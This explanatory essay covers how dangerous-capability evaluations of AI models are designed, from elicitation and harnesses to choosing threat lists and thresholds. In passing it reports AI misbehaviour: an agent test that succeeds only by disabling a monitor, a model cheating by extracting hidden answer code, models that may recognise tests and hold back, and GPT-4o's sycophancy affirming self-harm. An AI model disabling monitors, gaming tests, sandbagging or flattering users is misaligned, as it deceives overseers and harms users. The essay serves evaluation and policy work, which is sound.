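# Evaluating dangerous capabilities of AI models: choosing threats, designing test contexts and inspecting model internals

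## What dangerous-capability evaluations test and what they can show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or assisting with a biological weapon. Companies that build large models run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent organisations also run some. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

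A capability counts as dangerous when it would make a specified serious harm materially easier, faster, larger or harder to detect. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing for such capabilities systematically. It focused on harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and named nine capabilities that could contribute to them, including cyber-offence and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. Few of the nine are harmful in themselves. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help maintainers as well as attackers, so a test result means little unless it is linked to a specific threat.

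### Terms that are easy to confuse

A **capability** is something a model can do, while a **propensity** is something it tends to do, unprompted or under pressure. Evidence about one can be almost useless for judging the other. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in one test set. That figure measures the model's behaviour, not how much help it could give if it stopped refusing. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Under that rule, the developer still has to make a separate argument from evidence of good behaviour.

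A **threat model** describes who could cause what harm with an AI model's help, and how. A **risk scenario** is one specific case of a threat model, with the type of target, time frame and other conditions fixed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives a cybersecurity example. The threat model is that AI enables experts to build weapons that only states could build before. In the risk scenario, one expert uses an AI system to write malware comparable to Stuxnet and attacks a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment.

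**Elicitation** means drawing out a model's best credible performance on a task, for example by giving it clear instructions or a second attempt. The **harness** is the software around the model that provides prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. Choosing the harness is part of elicitation because a poor one can keep a capable model from performing well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) says that published scores mix up what the model can do with what the scaffold (another word for much of the harness) lets it do.

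The last set of terms concerns how much of the model an evaluator may examine. A mechanic who may only drive the car has **black-box access**, one who may also plug a reader into the diagnostic port has **grey-box access**, and one who may take the engine apart has **white-box access**. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, fill in the categories:

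| Access | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning trace (the intermediate text it writes before answering) |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or train it further on chosen data |
| White-box | Also view and change its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) in full, and train it towards any objective |

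Black-box access can include versions of a model other than the public product. Charnock and colleagues classify access to "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, as black-box because the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs.

### How the tests became part of release decisions

Some of this testing predates the 2023 proposal. Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested whether they could spread and sustain themselves. Shevlane and colleagues added a general case for building such tests into decisions about training, deployment and security. It helped that the 21 signatories included people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December of that year, *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, had a section on dangerous capabilities. The models solved entry-level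 hacking challenges but struggled with any that needed longer planning.

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early suite of tests, which Phuong (2024) described that July in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. Agents attempted hacking puzzles, and models tried to persuade human volunteers. Other tasks tested whether an agent could keep itself running, for instance by opening an email account and a Bitcoin address. In one test of self-reasoning, an agent had to write an email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words, so it could succeed only by noticing and disabling the monitor. Phuong said that the link between the tests and the threat models was "very rough" and that none of the tests was hard enough for a pass to justify drastic action.

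Company safety frameworks linked evaluation results to decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in 2024. As Phuong described it, DeepMind's framework covered seven threat models and committed the company to adding safeguards once a model reached an evaluation's threshold, which should happen some time before the capability became critical.

In 2026 developers do most of the testing, since they have the deepest access to their models and know the most about how they built them. Among governments, Britain's AI Security Institute runs some of the most demanding cyber tests. OpenAI has described one in which the institute switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the model's underlying capability. The United States has a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for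 AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported it complete in August, but the White House had still not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

The third group is outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and developers set the terms of their work. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning traces. It also signed a non-disclosure agreement under which OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that rested on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Time is often short as well, so evaluators may miss what is hard to find. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had less than a week with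 Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested badly, and the score is the same in both cases. This asymmetry is central to Barnett and Thiergart's argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one.

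A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark, included a set of programs with a common kind of memory error, and GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a better harness, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

Suppose serious harm becomes possible when a model's performance reaches some level *T*. Let *E* be the best performance the evaluators obtained, *A* the best the most capable relevant attacker could obtain, and *M* the best possible under any conditions. Neither *E* nor *A* can exceed *M*, and a test measures only *E*.

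- If *E* ≥ *T*, then *M* ≥ *T*, and the model has the capability.
- If *E* < *T*, nothing follows about *A* or *M* without a further premise.
- To rule out misuse, the evaluators need *A* ≤ *E* as well. They must have done at least as good a job as any attacker would.
- To rule out harm by a model acting on its own, they need *M* < *T*, and no test measures *M*.

In the CyberSecEval case, *E* was 5% and *A* turned out to be at least 71%. The **elicitation gap**, the difference between what the test drew out and what a capable user could draw out, was therefore at least 66 percentage points. An evaluator who had set *T* at 50% would have cleared the model based on the first result.

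An evaluator with a helpful-only model, permission to retrain it and a few good specialists can probably get more out of the model than an amateur criminal could. If the model still fails a test of a dangerous task, that is decent evidence that an amateur criminal couldn't get it to do the task either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that evaluators can outdo a state, and they point out that evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

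The problem persists even though models have become better at using tools unaided, which Barnett and Thiergart thought might make it fade. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in view. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, describes the asymmetry in almost the same terms. Elsewhere it says that dangerous-capability tests establish "upper bounds", but such bounds hold only for a given amount of effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also concludes that today's tests cannot establish that a model lacks a particular harmful ability or tendency.

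This is why several developers now write in their reports that they can no longer rule out a high level of biological or cyber risk. That statement is a stronger reason for caution than a report that the model did not show a dangerous capability when tested, though it is weaker than saying the model has the capability.

Successes need checking too, because a model can get credit for a task without doing it. METR estimated how long a software task can be, in human working time, for GPT-5.6 Sol to have a 50% chance of completing it. The model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those runs. METR regards none of these as a robust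 measurement. Extracting the hidden code does show an ability, arguably one that a security evaluator should care about, but the test was designed to measure a different one.

A model's memory can also make a result hard to interpret. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find a flaw in some code. If the flaw was in its training data, the model may recall the solution. If it has internet access, it may look the flaw up. In either case, success shows that the model can exploit known flaws, but the evaluator wanted to know whether it can discover new ones. Cutting off internet access prevents the model from looking the flaw up, but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers are online.

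### What a reassuring result takes for granted

A model's failure on a test proves little by itself, so a developer who argues from failed tests that a model is safe needs extra premises. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists these premises, starting from the procedure that the company frameworks share. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design **proxy tasks** (safe tasks whose results stand in for those of dangerous ones), try to get the model to do them, and take some action, such as withholding release, if it can. Concluding that an existing model is safe to deploy because it could not do the proxy tasks requires three assumptions.

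The evaluators must have thought of every relevant threat. The proxy tasks must be valid, meaning that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. Someone who fails a swimming test, for example, may still be able to cross a river by boat. The evaluators must also have elicited the model's abilities adequately. Barnett and Thiergart judge each assumption separately for misuse by people and for harm by a model acting autonomously, and they reach very different conclusions for the two.

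| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Perhaps justifiable with domain experts; hard against states | The model may notice routes that no human has |
| Proxy tasks valid | Perhaps justifiable with enough domain knowledge | The model may cause harm by a route that needs none of the tested skills |
| Abilities elicited | Perhaps justifiable if evaluators have tools that attackers lack | Evaluators must get close to the model's true limit, with no known way to confirm it |

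Forecasting is harder again. A developer deciding whether to train a *future* model looks for precursor abilities, milder skills that ought to appear before the dangerous ones, and plans to stop when it sees them. Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions behind this plan. Three carry over from existing models: coverage of threats, validity of proxies and adequate elicitation, now applied to future threats and to precursors. The other four are new:

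- The precursor really is a prerequisite. A model will presumably write simple programs before it writes subtly sabotaged ones, but few cases are that clear.
- The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is wide enough, and testing frequent enough, that someone notices the first before the second arrives.
- Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power.
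- Their forecasts from all this are accurate, which nobody can yet support with a long track record.

Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote both papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that regulators should make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and should halt development where the defence is inadequate. Whether to halt development is a policy judgement that the list does not settle, since a developer could also respond to a shaky assumption with stronger safeguards or a narrower release. Requiring developers to publish and defend their assumptions seems hard to object to, and on present evidence it would expose gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published policies, gave one company 50% for its justification that its elicitation matches what attackers would attempt. The company had promised intensive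 elicitation but had not argued that it would be enough.

### Three choices behind every result

These assumptions depend on choices the evaluator makes. Coverage depends on the list of threats, because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody listed. Elicitation depends on the test context, meaning the instructions, tools, harness and budget. Proxy validity depends on both, since someone has to translate a threat into a task and then give the model a fair chance to complete it.

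Evaluators also choose how far to look inside the model, which affects how well they can explain why it succeeded or failed. Suppose an agent fails to get from one machine to another in a simulated network. It may not know how, it may have refused, it may have recognised the test and held back, or the harness may have lost the agent's notes halfway through. The score is zero in each case. Charnock and colleagues note that the reasoning trace can help separate a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a real limit, and that retraining the model or examining its activations can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. A trace may also show that a model succeeded because it remembered the answer.

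Shevlane and colleagues include threat coverage, surfacing latent abilities and studying internal mechanisms among eleven desirable qualities of an evaluation, but do not present the three as a method. Detailed guidance on separate parts came later from different groups. Gekker and colleagues explain how to get from a decision to a threat and then to a test, OpenAI covers harnesses and budgets, and Charnock and colleagues cover access. Of the three qualities, internal inspection is the least developed in practice. It is also the obvious place to look for a way around the asymmetry, because Barnett and Thiergart limit their strongest claims to methods that judge a model by its observed behaviour. However, outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

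## Choosing the list of threats

Evaluators mostly find the dangers they look for. If one tests a model for help with hacking and another tests it for help with propaganda, both can test well and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Evaluators should therefore choose the **threat list**, the set of threat models and risk scenarios that an evaluation is meant to cover, before they write any tests.

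### From a decision to a list

Gekker and colleagues work through an example in which an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The worry is that it might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Their advice covers the early steps of choosing a list, and company frameworks help with the rest. In order, an evaluator should:

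1. Name the decision that the results will inform.
2. Set its scope in time and place.
3. Gather candidate threats.
4. Screen them against written criteria.
5. Record what the list leaves out, and why.
6. Set a date for revising the list.

The decision comes first because it affects how complete the list has to be. Gekker and colleagues ask whether the official will rely on the evaluation alone, and whether experts will interpret the results or an automatic system will issue a verdict. An automatic system needs a fuller list because it will not notice a missing threat, as experts might.

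Setting the scope rules out some threats with almost no effort. The official in the example cares only about the next year and infrastructure in one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a scenario about attacking one. Gekker and colleagues then narrow the example to insiders, meaning developers who already work for the organisation under attack.

A narrow scope can also leave out important threats. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and it warned that internal development and testing become riskier as the models improve. An evaluator who considered only threats arising after public release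 would have no reason to list harm that a model does during training or testing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the large AI companies in the forum usually gather candidate threats. Developers begin with broad domains, such as biological weapons. Experts then help them write more detailed accounts of how the harm could occur, based on past events and expected model capabilities. Gekker and colleagues warn that listing every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and suggest starting with the core needs and refining the list while building the tests.

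Evaluators tend to neglect the last step, reviewing the list. OpenAI promises to review its main categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant, but gives no date. Its current framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced a revision only in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of a large jump in one model's hacking ability. Anthropic revises more often. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records changes to two thresholds since the previous report. A fixed review date seems worth having even for a company that also responds to events, because without one the list may not change until something goes wrong.

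### The lists in force in late 2026

OpenAI lists threats in two separate documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which the company measures for each deployment the framework covers, and Research Categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This framework is the company's public summary under the EU code, so its four categories indicate how one large developer interprets the code.

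Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out capability thresholds and the protections required at each. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, sets research priorities and does not commit anyone to run a test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) oversaw its 2026 edition as the steering committee.

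| Threat | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, four thresholds | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, with threat models still in development | Not among the four | Named |
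| Cyberattack | Tracked | Listed, with risk tiers | Not among the four | Named |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | One threshold, which also covers other fields of research | Named |
| Models that escape or undermine human control | Research only | Listed, with mostly exploratory tiers | One threshold, for sabotage by misaligned systems | Named |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Listed, but exploratory | Not among the four | Named |
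| Sexual abuse imagery | Not listed | Not listed | Not among the four | Named |
| Harm to users' mental health | Not listed | Not listed | Not among the four | Named |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only threat that every list treats as a priority. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about hacking itself, for example, even though Bengio and colleagues single out the company's Claude Mythos Preview for a significant increase in cyber capability. Anthropic says its policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority, and that it covers other risks and legal requirements in separate documents, so the omission does not show that it ignores cyberattacks. Readers may therefore need several documents to find out what a company tests for.

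The last two rows concern harms that are already happening. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. They also report that chatbots have been involved in suicides, sometimes after supporting a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs. The companies leave these harms off their lists mainly because the lists are for disasters. OpenAI notes that its other safety work addresses many harms below the framework's threshold.

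The threshold for severe harm varies, even within one company. In the Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. A ransomware attack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count as severe under the second definition but not the first. Anthropic gives no general figure and refers to harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

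### Criteria, and two threats to try them on

OpenAI has the most explicit test for what belongs on its list. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level given above.
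- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure would put it right.

The other documents use looser criteria. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of severe harm that are "foreseeable and material". Anthropic has no checklist but gives reasons for particular choices. One of its thresholds covers the automation of research in several fields, including energy and robotics, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research. It argues that this field probably suits current models best and is easier to assess, and that faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats. The Frontier Model Forum describes a focus on high-severity harms, especially to national security. Bengio and colleagues sought broad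 agreement among many contributors, which may help explain why their document names so many threats.

Cyberattack passes OpenAI's test fairly easily. It is plausible because Anthropic reported in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, that someone had misused its model for a largely automated set of attacks. It is measurable because a test can have a clear success condition, such as reaching a particular machine in a simulated network. Shutting down a hospital or a power grid does immediate harm, even if engineers can later repair the flaw. The case for severity rests more on reasoning than on experience. OpenAI argues that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software could let a single actor attack military or industrial systems.

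Whether the threat is "net new" is less obvious, since states and criminals were breaking into networks long before 2021. It meets this criterion only if its description specifies what has changed. A cyberattack on a hospital is not new, but a cyberattack on a well-defended hospital by one person with no training and a few hundred dollars might be. Because the criterion is hard to apply to a broad category, an evaluator should write at least a rough scenario before screening. The question had become practical by September 2026, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had placed the company's Astra model at Critical, the framework's highest level for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

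Persuasion is the disputed case. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and pointing to the framework's definition of severe harm. It added that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and that it would continue to forbid political manipulation and investigate influence operations. The company did not go through the five criteria one by one, but a reader can:

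| Criterion | Cyberattack | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes; largely automated attacks have happened | Yes; influence operations already exist |
| Measurable | Yes, for many kinds of attack | Partly; a test can show whether a model changes someone's mind in one conversation, but that is a long way from changing an election |
| Severe | Yes, by argument | Depends on the definition, since a manipulated election may kill nobody |
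| Net new | Yes, if the scenario names the change in actor, scale or cost | Arguable; propaganda is old, but cheap messages tailored to each person are less so |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually immediate | Often gradual, but an election is hard to rerun |

Whether to list persuasion depends mostly on how severe its harms are judged to be. Someone who counts damage to democratic institutions as a severe harm in itself has good reason to list it, much more than someone who counts only deaths and financial losses. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference and coordinated campaigns to undermine democratic processes. But the framework sets no risk tiers for this category, and OpenAI argues in it that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

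That argument has some force, because a successful influence operation needs accounts, an audience and time, which a developer can look for in usage data but not in a laboratory. But it concerns how to respond to the threat, which could stay on the list marked "monitor after release". It also fails for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer has no usage data to monitor.

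The "measurable" criterion is much better suited to deciding what to test now than to deciding what is dangerous. A poor test wastes effort and may give false comfort, but a threat that is hard to test can still be serious. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its Research Categories partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, which has little to do with how dangerous the weapons are. OpenAI keeps the threat in a second, public category and gives its reasons, so that readers don't make the worst mistake, which would be to take an untested threat for an unimportant one. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

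### How detailed a list should be

A list of threats is detailed enough when two evaluators working separately from the same entry would build similar tests. If the entry is only "cyberattack", one evaluator might set hacking puzzles and another might ask the model to write deceptive emails. Both would report a score for cyberattack, but the scores would measure largely different abilities.

For most threats this means fixing at least the actor, the target and the outcome. Gekker and colleagues' example shows how much the actor matters. An insider already knows the organisation and can probably act from within its network, so the ability to research the target from outside hardly matters, while the ability to move from one machine to another matters a lot. Suppose that an evaluator takes their example and chooses a water supplier as the target:

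| Detail | Too vague | Specific enough | What it settles in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "A hacker" | A software developer at the company, with no security training | Where the attack starts, and what the user already knows |
| Target | "A utility" | The company's internal network, with standard security software | Which machines and defences to simulate |
| Outcome | "Damage" | Access to the systems that run the pumps, without setting off an alarm | What counts as success |

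Before turning a threat description into a capability and a threshold, the evaluator can check it by giving it to two colleagues and asking each to sketch a test. If one colleague simulates a network with no defences and the other includes a security team, the description needs to specify the defences. It is detailed enough when the two tests differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the name of the fictional company.

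Further splitting quickly multiplies the scenarios to test. Suppose an evaluator distinguishes four kinds of actor (state teams, criminal groups, lone experts and insiders), five kinds of target (power, water, hospitals, banks and nuclear plants) and three outcomes (stolen data, extortion and interrupted service). That makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 scenarios. The official in Gekker and colleagues' example cares only about insiders, which leaves 15, and has no nuclear plants, which leaves 12. Some of these can share a test. If hospitals and banks run similar office networks, an insider may need much the same skills to steal data from either.

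Too much detail can also make a test's results harder to generalize. For example, evaluators may learn little about other water companies from a test built around one company's arrangement of machines. They can reduce this problem by fixing the details that change the difficulty of the task and varying the rest.

Published lists will usually be vaguer than the ones evaluators work from, because a precise account of the most promising routes to a disaster could help someone cause one. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property. Outside readers who see a one-word entry such as "cyber" therefore cannot tell whether the developer has a more detailed list. Developers could help by publishing the number of scenarios under each entry and the kinds of actor and target they cover.

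### A worked example from biology

OpenAI splits the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation (forming a plan), acquisition (obtaining materials), magnification (producing the agent), formulation (preparing it) and release. Experts in the field developed the tests, which check whether a model can supply critical and sensitive information across these stages, including help when laboratory work goes wrong.

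The framework also separates two kinds of user. Its High threshold concerns novices with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. One route to its Critical threshold concerns experts who want to develop a highly dangerous new one. Combined with the five stages, this gives ten combinations, and an evaluator can check which ones the tests cover. For example, a large set of questions about laboratory work might cover two or three combinations well and the others hardly at all.

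Reporting scores by stage matters for the same reason. Suppose a test has the same number of questions on each of five stages. A model that scores 90% on four stages and 10% on the fifth averages 74%, as does a model that scores 74% on every stage, but the two could be useful to very different people. Someone who already has the skills for the fifth stage might get more from the first model, while a novice might get more from the second.

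Anthropic divides the work differently from OpenAI. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. Anthropic lists design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination as relevant parts of the work. The last two closely match OpenAI's final stages, but OpenAI has separate stages for acquiring and multiplying material, while Anthropic gives more prominence to design and validation. That emphasis is reasonable because designing something new is a larger part of the problem for an expert team than for a novice copying a known threat. Because of these differences, both companies could report a result for "biological weapons" after asking largely different questions.

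### Threats that nobody listed

The most serious objection to any threat list is that it covers only what the people who wrote it imagined. Barnett and Thiergart made complete coverage one of the assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe, and recent experience supports their doubts, since tests have missed even a fairly ordinary problem. Bengio and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. The model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm.

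One response is to do some of the testing without a list. Bengio and colleagues call for fast, exploratory testing that screens broadly for unknown risks before release. They cite a competition that shows how large numbers of testers can help. Participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use, probably far more than any company's own staff would find. But these participants knew they were trying to defeat safeguards. Testers looking for unknown dangers have to recognise them without knowing what they look like.

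Evaluators can also learn about threats from how people use the models. Bengio and colleagues describe research on posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on the subject. An evaluator who followed the forum could have added the threat to the list before the press covered it. This method works best for harms that are common and build up gradually. It is a poor way to learn about engineered pandemics, because the first incident could already be catastrophic.

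Evaluators depend more on expert judgement for rare disasters. Bengio and colleagues recommend structured techniques from fields such as nuclear safety and aircraft control, where engineers must assess accidents that have not happened yet, and note that few AI developers use them so far. Experts from several fields can catch some of one another's omissions, but they may still share blind spots, and they have little experience of what a very capable model acting on its own might try. Anthropic devotes a section of its August report to the claim that its threat modelling for misaligned models is sufficient. Publishing that claim is useful because others can dispute it, but evaluators cannot establish it by running more of the same tests.

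These methods make omissions less likely, and together they are probably worth a fixed share of the budget.

### Long lists and limited time

But adding threats to the list leaves less effort for testing each one. If an outside team has the 20 working days that the EU's code suggests and divides them equally among the 12 insider scenarios from the earlier example, each scenario gets less than two days, which is too little to test anything difficult well.

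One way to choose threats is to rank them by severity. OpenAI plans safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it gives priority to biological tests because the harm could be greater, and it uses their results as indicators for the whole category. This saves time and seems sensible while models' biological and chemical abilities rise together, but it could miss a model that had improved only at chemistry.

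Evaluators can also rank threats by how much the model's relevant capabilities have changed. The Frontier Model Forum describes relative capability assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model does consistently worse on relevant benchmarks than a model that was safe enough to release without safeguards, the developer may not need a more intensive test. If it does about as well as a model that needed safeguards, the same safeguards may be enough. In the example, a team could spend 4 days quickly comparing the models on all 12 scenarios, pick the 4 with the largest gains or the most severe outcomes, and spend 4 days on each.

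Small changes can add up, however. If five successive models each gain 4 percentage points on a test, no single comparison looks alarming, but the fifth model scores 20 points above the starting score. Evaluators can catch this by comparing each new model with the last one they tested in depth, as well as with its predecessor. They also need experts to look for narrow improvements, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can have similar general scores while one is better in an area that matters for a particular threat.

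Evaluators can therefore list many threats without fully testing each one. For each threat, they can record whether they tested it in depth, quickly compared the model with an earlier one, left the threat to monitoring after release or did nothing. The longer list then takes little more work than a shorter one, and readers can see how the evaluators divided their effort.

### Who decides what goes on the list

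Developers mostly decide for themselves which threats to test for, which creates a conflict of interest. Failing a test can delay a product, so a company has some reason to leave out threats on which its models might do badly. It may also prefer threats that are easy to measure or that its staff already understand, and either tendency can distort the list even when the company acts in good faith.

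Developers have a good claim to be involved, since they were the first to write such lists. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that after Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and these frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This makes the laws a less independent check on the companies, because if the companies overlooked a threat, legislators who started from their frameworks may have overlooked it too.

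Even so, legal requirements seem to have widened at least one list. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework it wrote for its own use, but a year later it included manipulation in the one it wrote for regulators, and set a much lower bar for severe harm. Listing manipulation did not give the company a settled way to assess it before release, so its testing changed less than its written commitments.

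Outsiders can add threats to the list without waiting for the law. An independent evaluator can bring its own list, although it may lack the access or time to test everything on it. Anthropic argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether the resulting arguments are adequate. Under its current policy, outside reviewers examine some of its risk reports. Such reviewers would be more useful if they could ask for a threat to be added before testing begins, because there may be no time for new tests once they receive a report.

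## Turning a threat into a capability, a threshold and a test

After listing a threat, an evaluator must decide what to ask the model to do and what level of performance should prompt action. Gekker and colleagues do this in four steps: define the decision, specify the threats and risk scenarios, derive the critical capabilities, and set a threshold for each. The first two steps are already done for their example of the insider, a software developer with no security training who might attack the infrastructure company that employs them.

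### Which abilities would make a difference

Most attacks require several abilities, and testing a model for all of them wastes effort on things the attacker can already do. Gekker and colleagues suggest concentrating on abilities that remove a bottleneck, cover the hardest part of the work, or let someone attack on a much larger scale.

In the insider example, the developers can already write code, so help with programming matters as little as outside research on the target. Gekker and colleagues choose **lateral movement**, which is using control of one machine to reach other, more important ones while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

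This reasoning depends on knowing who the attacker is, and "a software developer" leaves open whether the attacker has accomplices, $20,000 or six months. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, with 29 tiers in total. The last column below applies this scheme to the insider. Its entries for money and time are assumptions, since the original example does not specify them.

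| Attribute | Range of tiers | The insider developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | From typing prompts into existing products to making breakthroughs in the field | Third of five: can build software around a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | From none to intuitive mastery | Second of five: knows the basic concepts of network security |
| Organisational capacity | From one person or a small cluster to an institution of 100 or more | First of five: acts alone |
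| Operational infrastructure | From public resources to large permanent facilities | Second of four: has an employee's access |
| Financial capacity | From under $1,000 to over $10 million | Second of five: $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time horizon | From under a day to over six months | Fourth of five: one to six months |

Each row affects the design of the test. Because the insider knows some basics, evaluators can give the model the steps that such a person could do unaided, already completed, so that it does not fail where its help isn't needed. The insider's money affects how large a computing budget the test should allow.

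Profiles can also distinguish attackers who sound equally dangerous and might all be labelled "moderately capable". Zhang compares a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone in a university laboratory with a group of five criminals who have rented infrastructure and moderate funds. The researcher already has the relevant knowledge, so evaluators should recruit expert participants and test whether a model helps them plan. The criminals know little about their targets, so evaluators should test whether a model supplies that knowledge.

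Few companies are this specific. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that several described no attacker at all, while others used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. Magic, a small AI company, gave one of the most detailed descriptions, of a talented computer science undergraduate spending three months and $1 million on computing. Tiers still leave some ambiguity. Zhang's microbiologist has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, but gets the second tier for technical sophistication, which is meant for people who run their own models. Two evaluators should probably fill in a profile separately and compare the results.

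CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes an attacker's distance to harm as a ladder up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are the things the actor needs, such as expertise, money, materials and access. Everyone starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others. A higher gate means the task is harder, though not necessarily more harmful.

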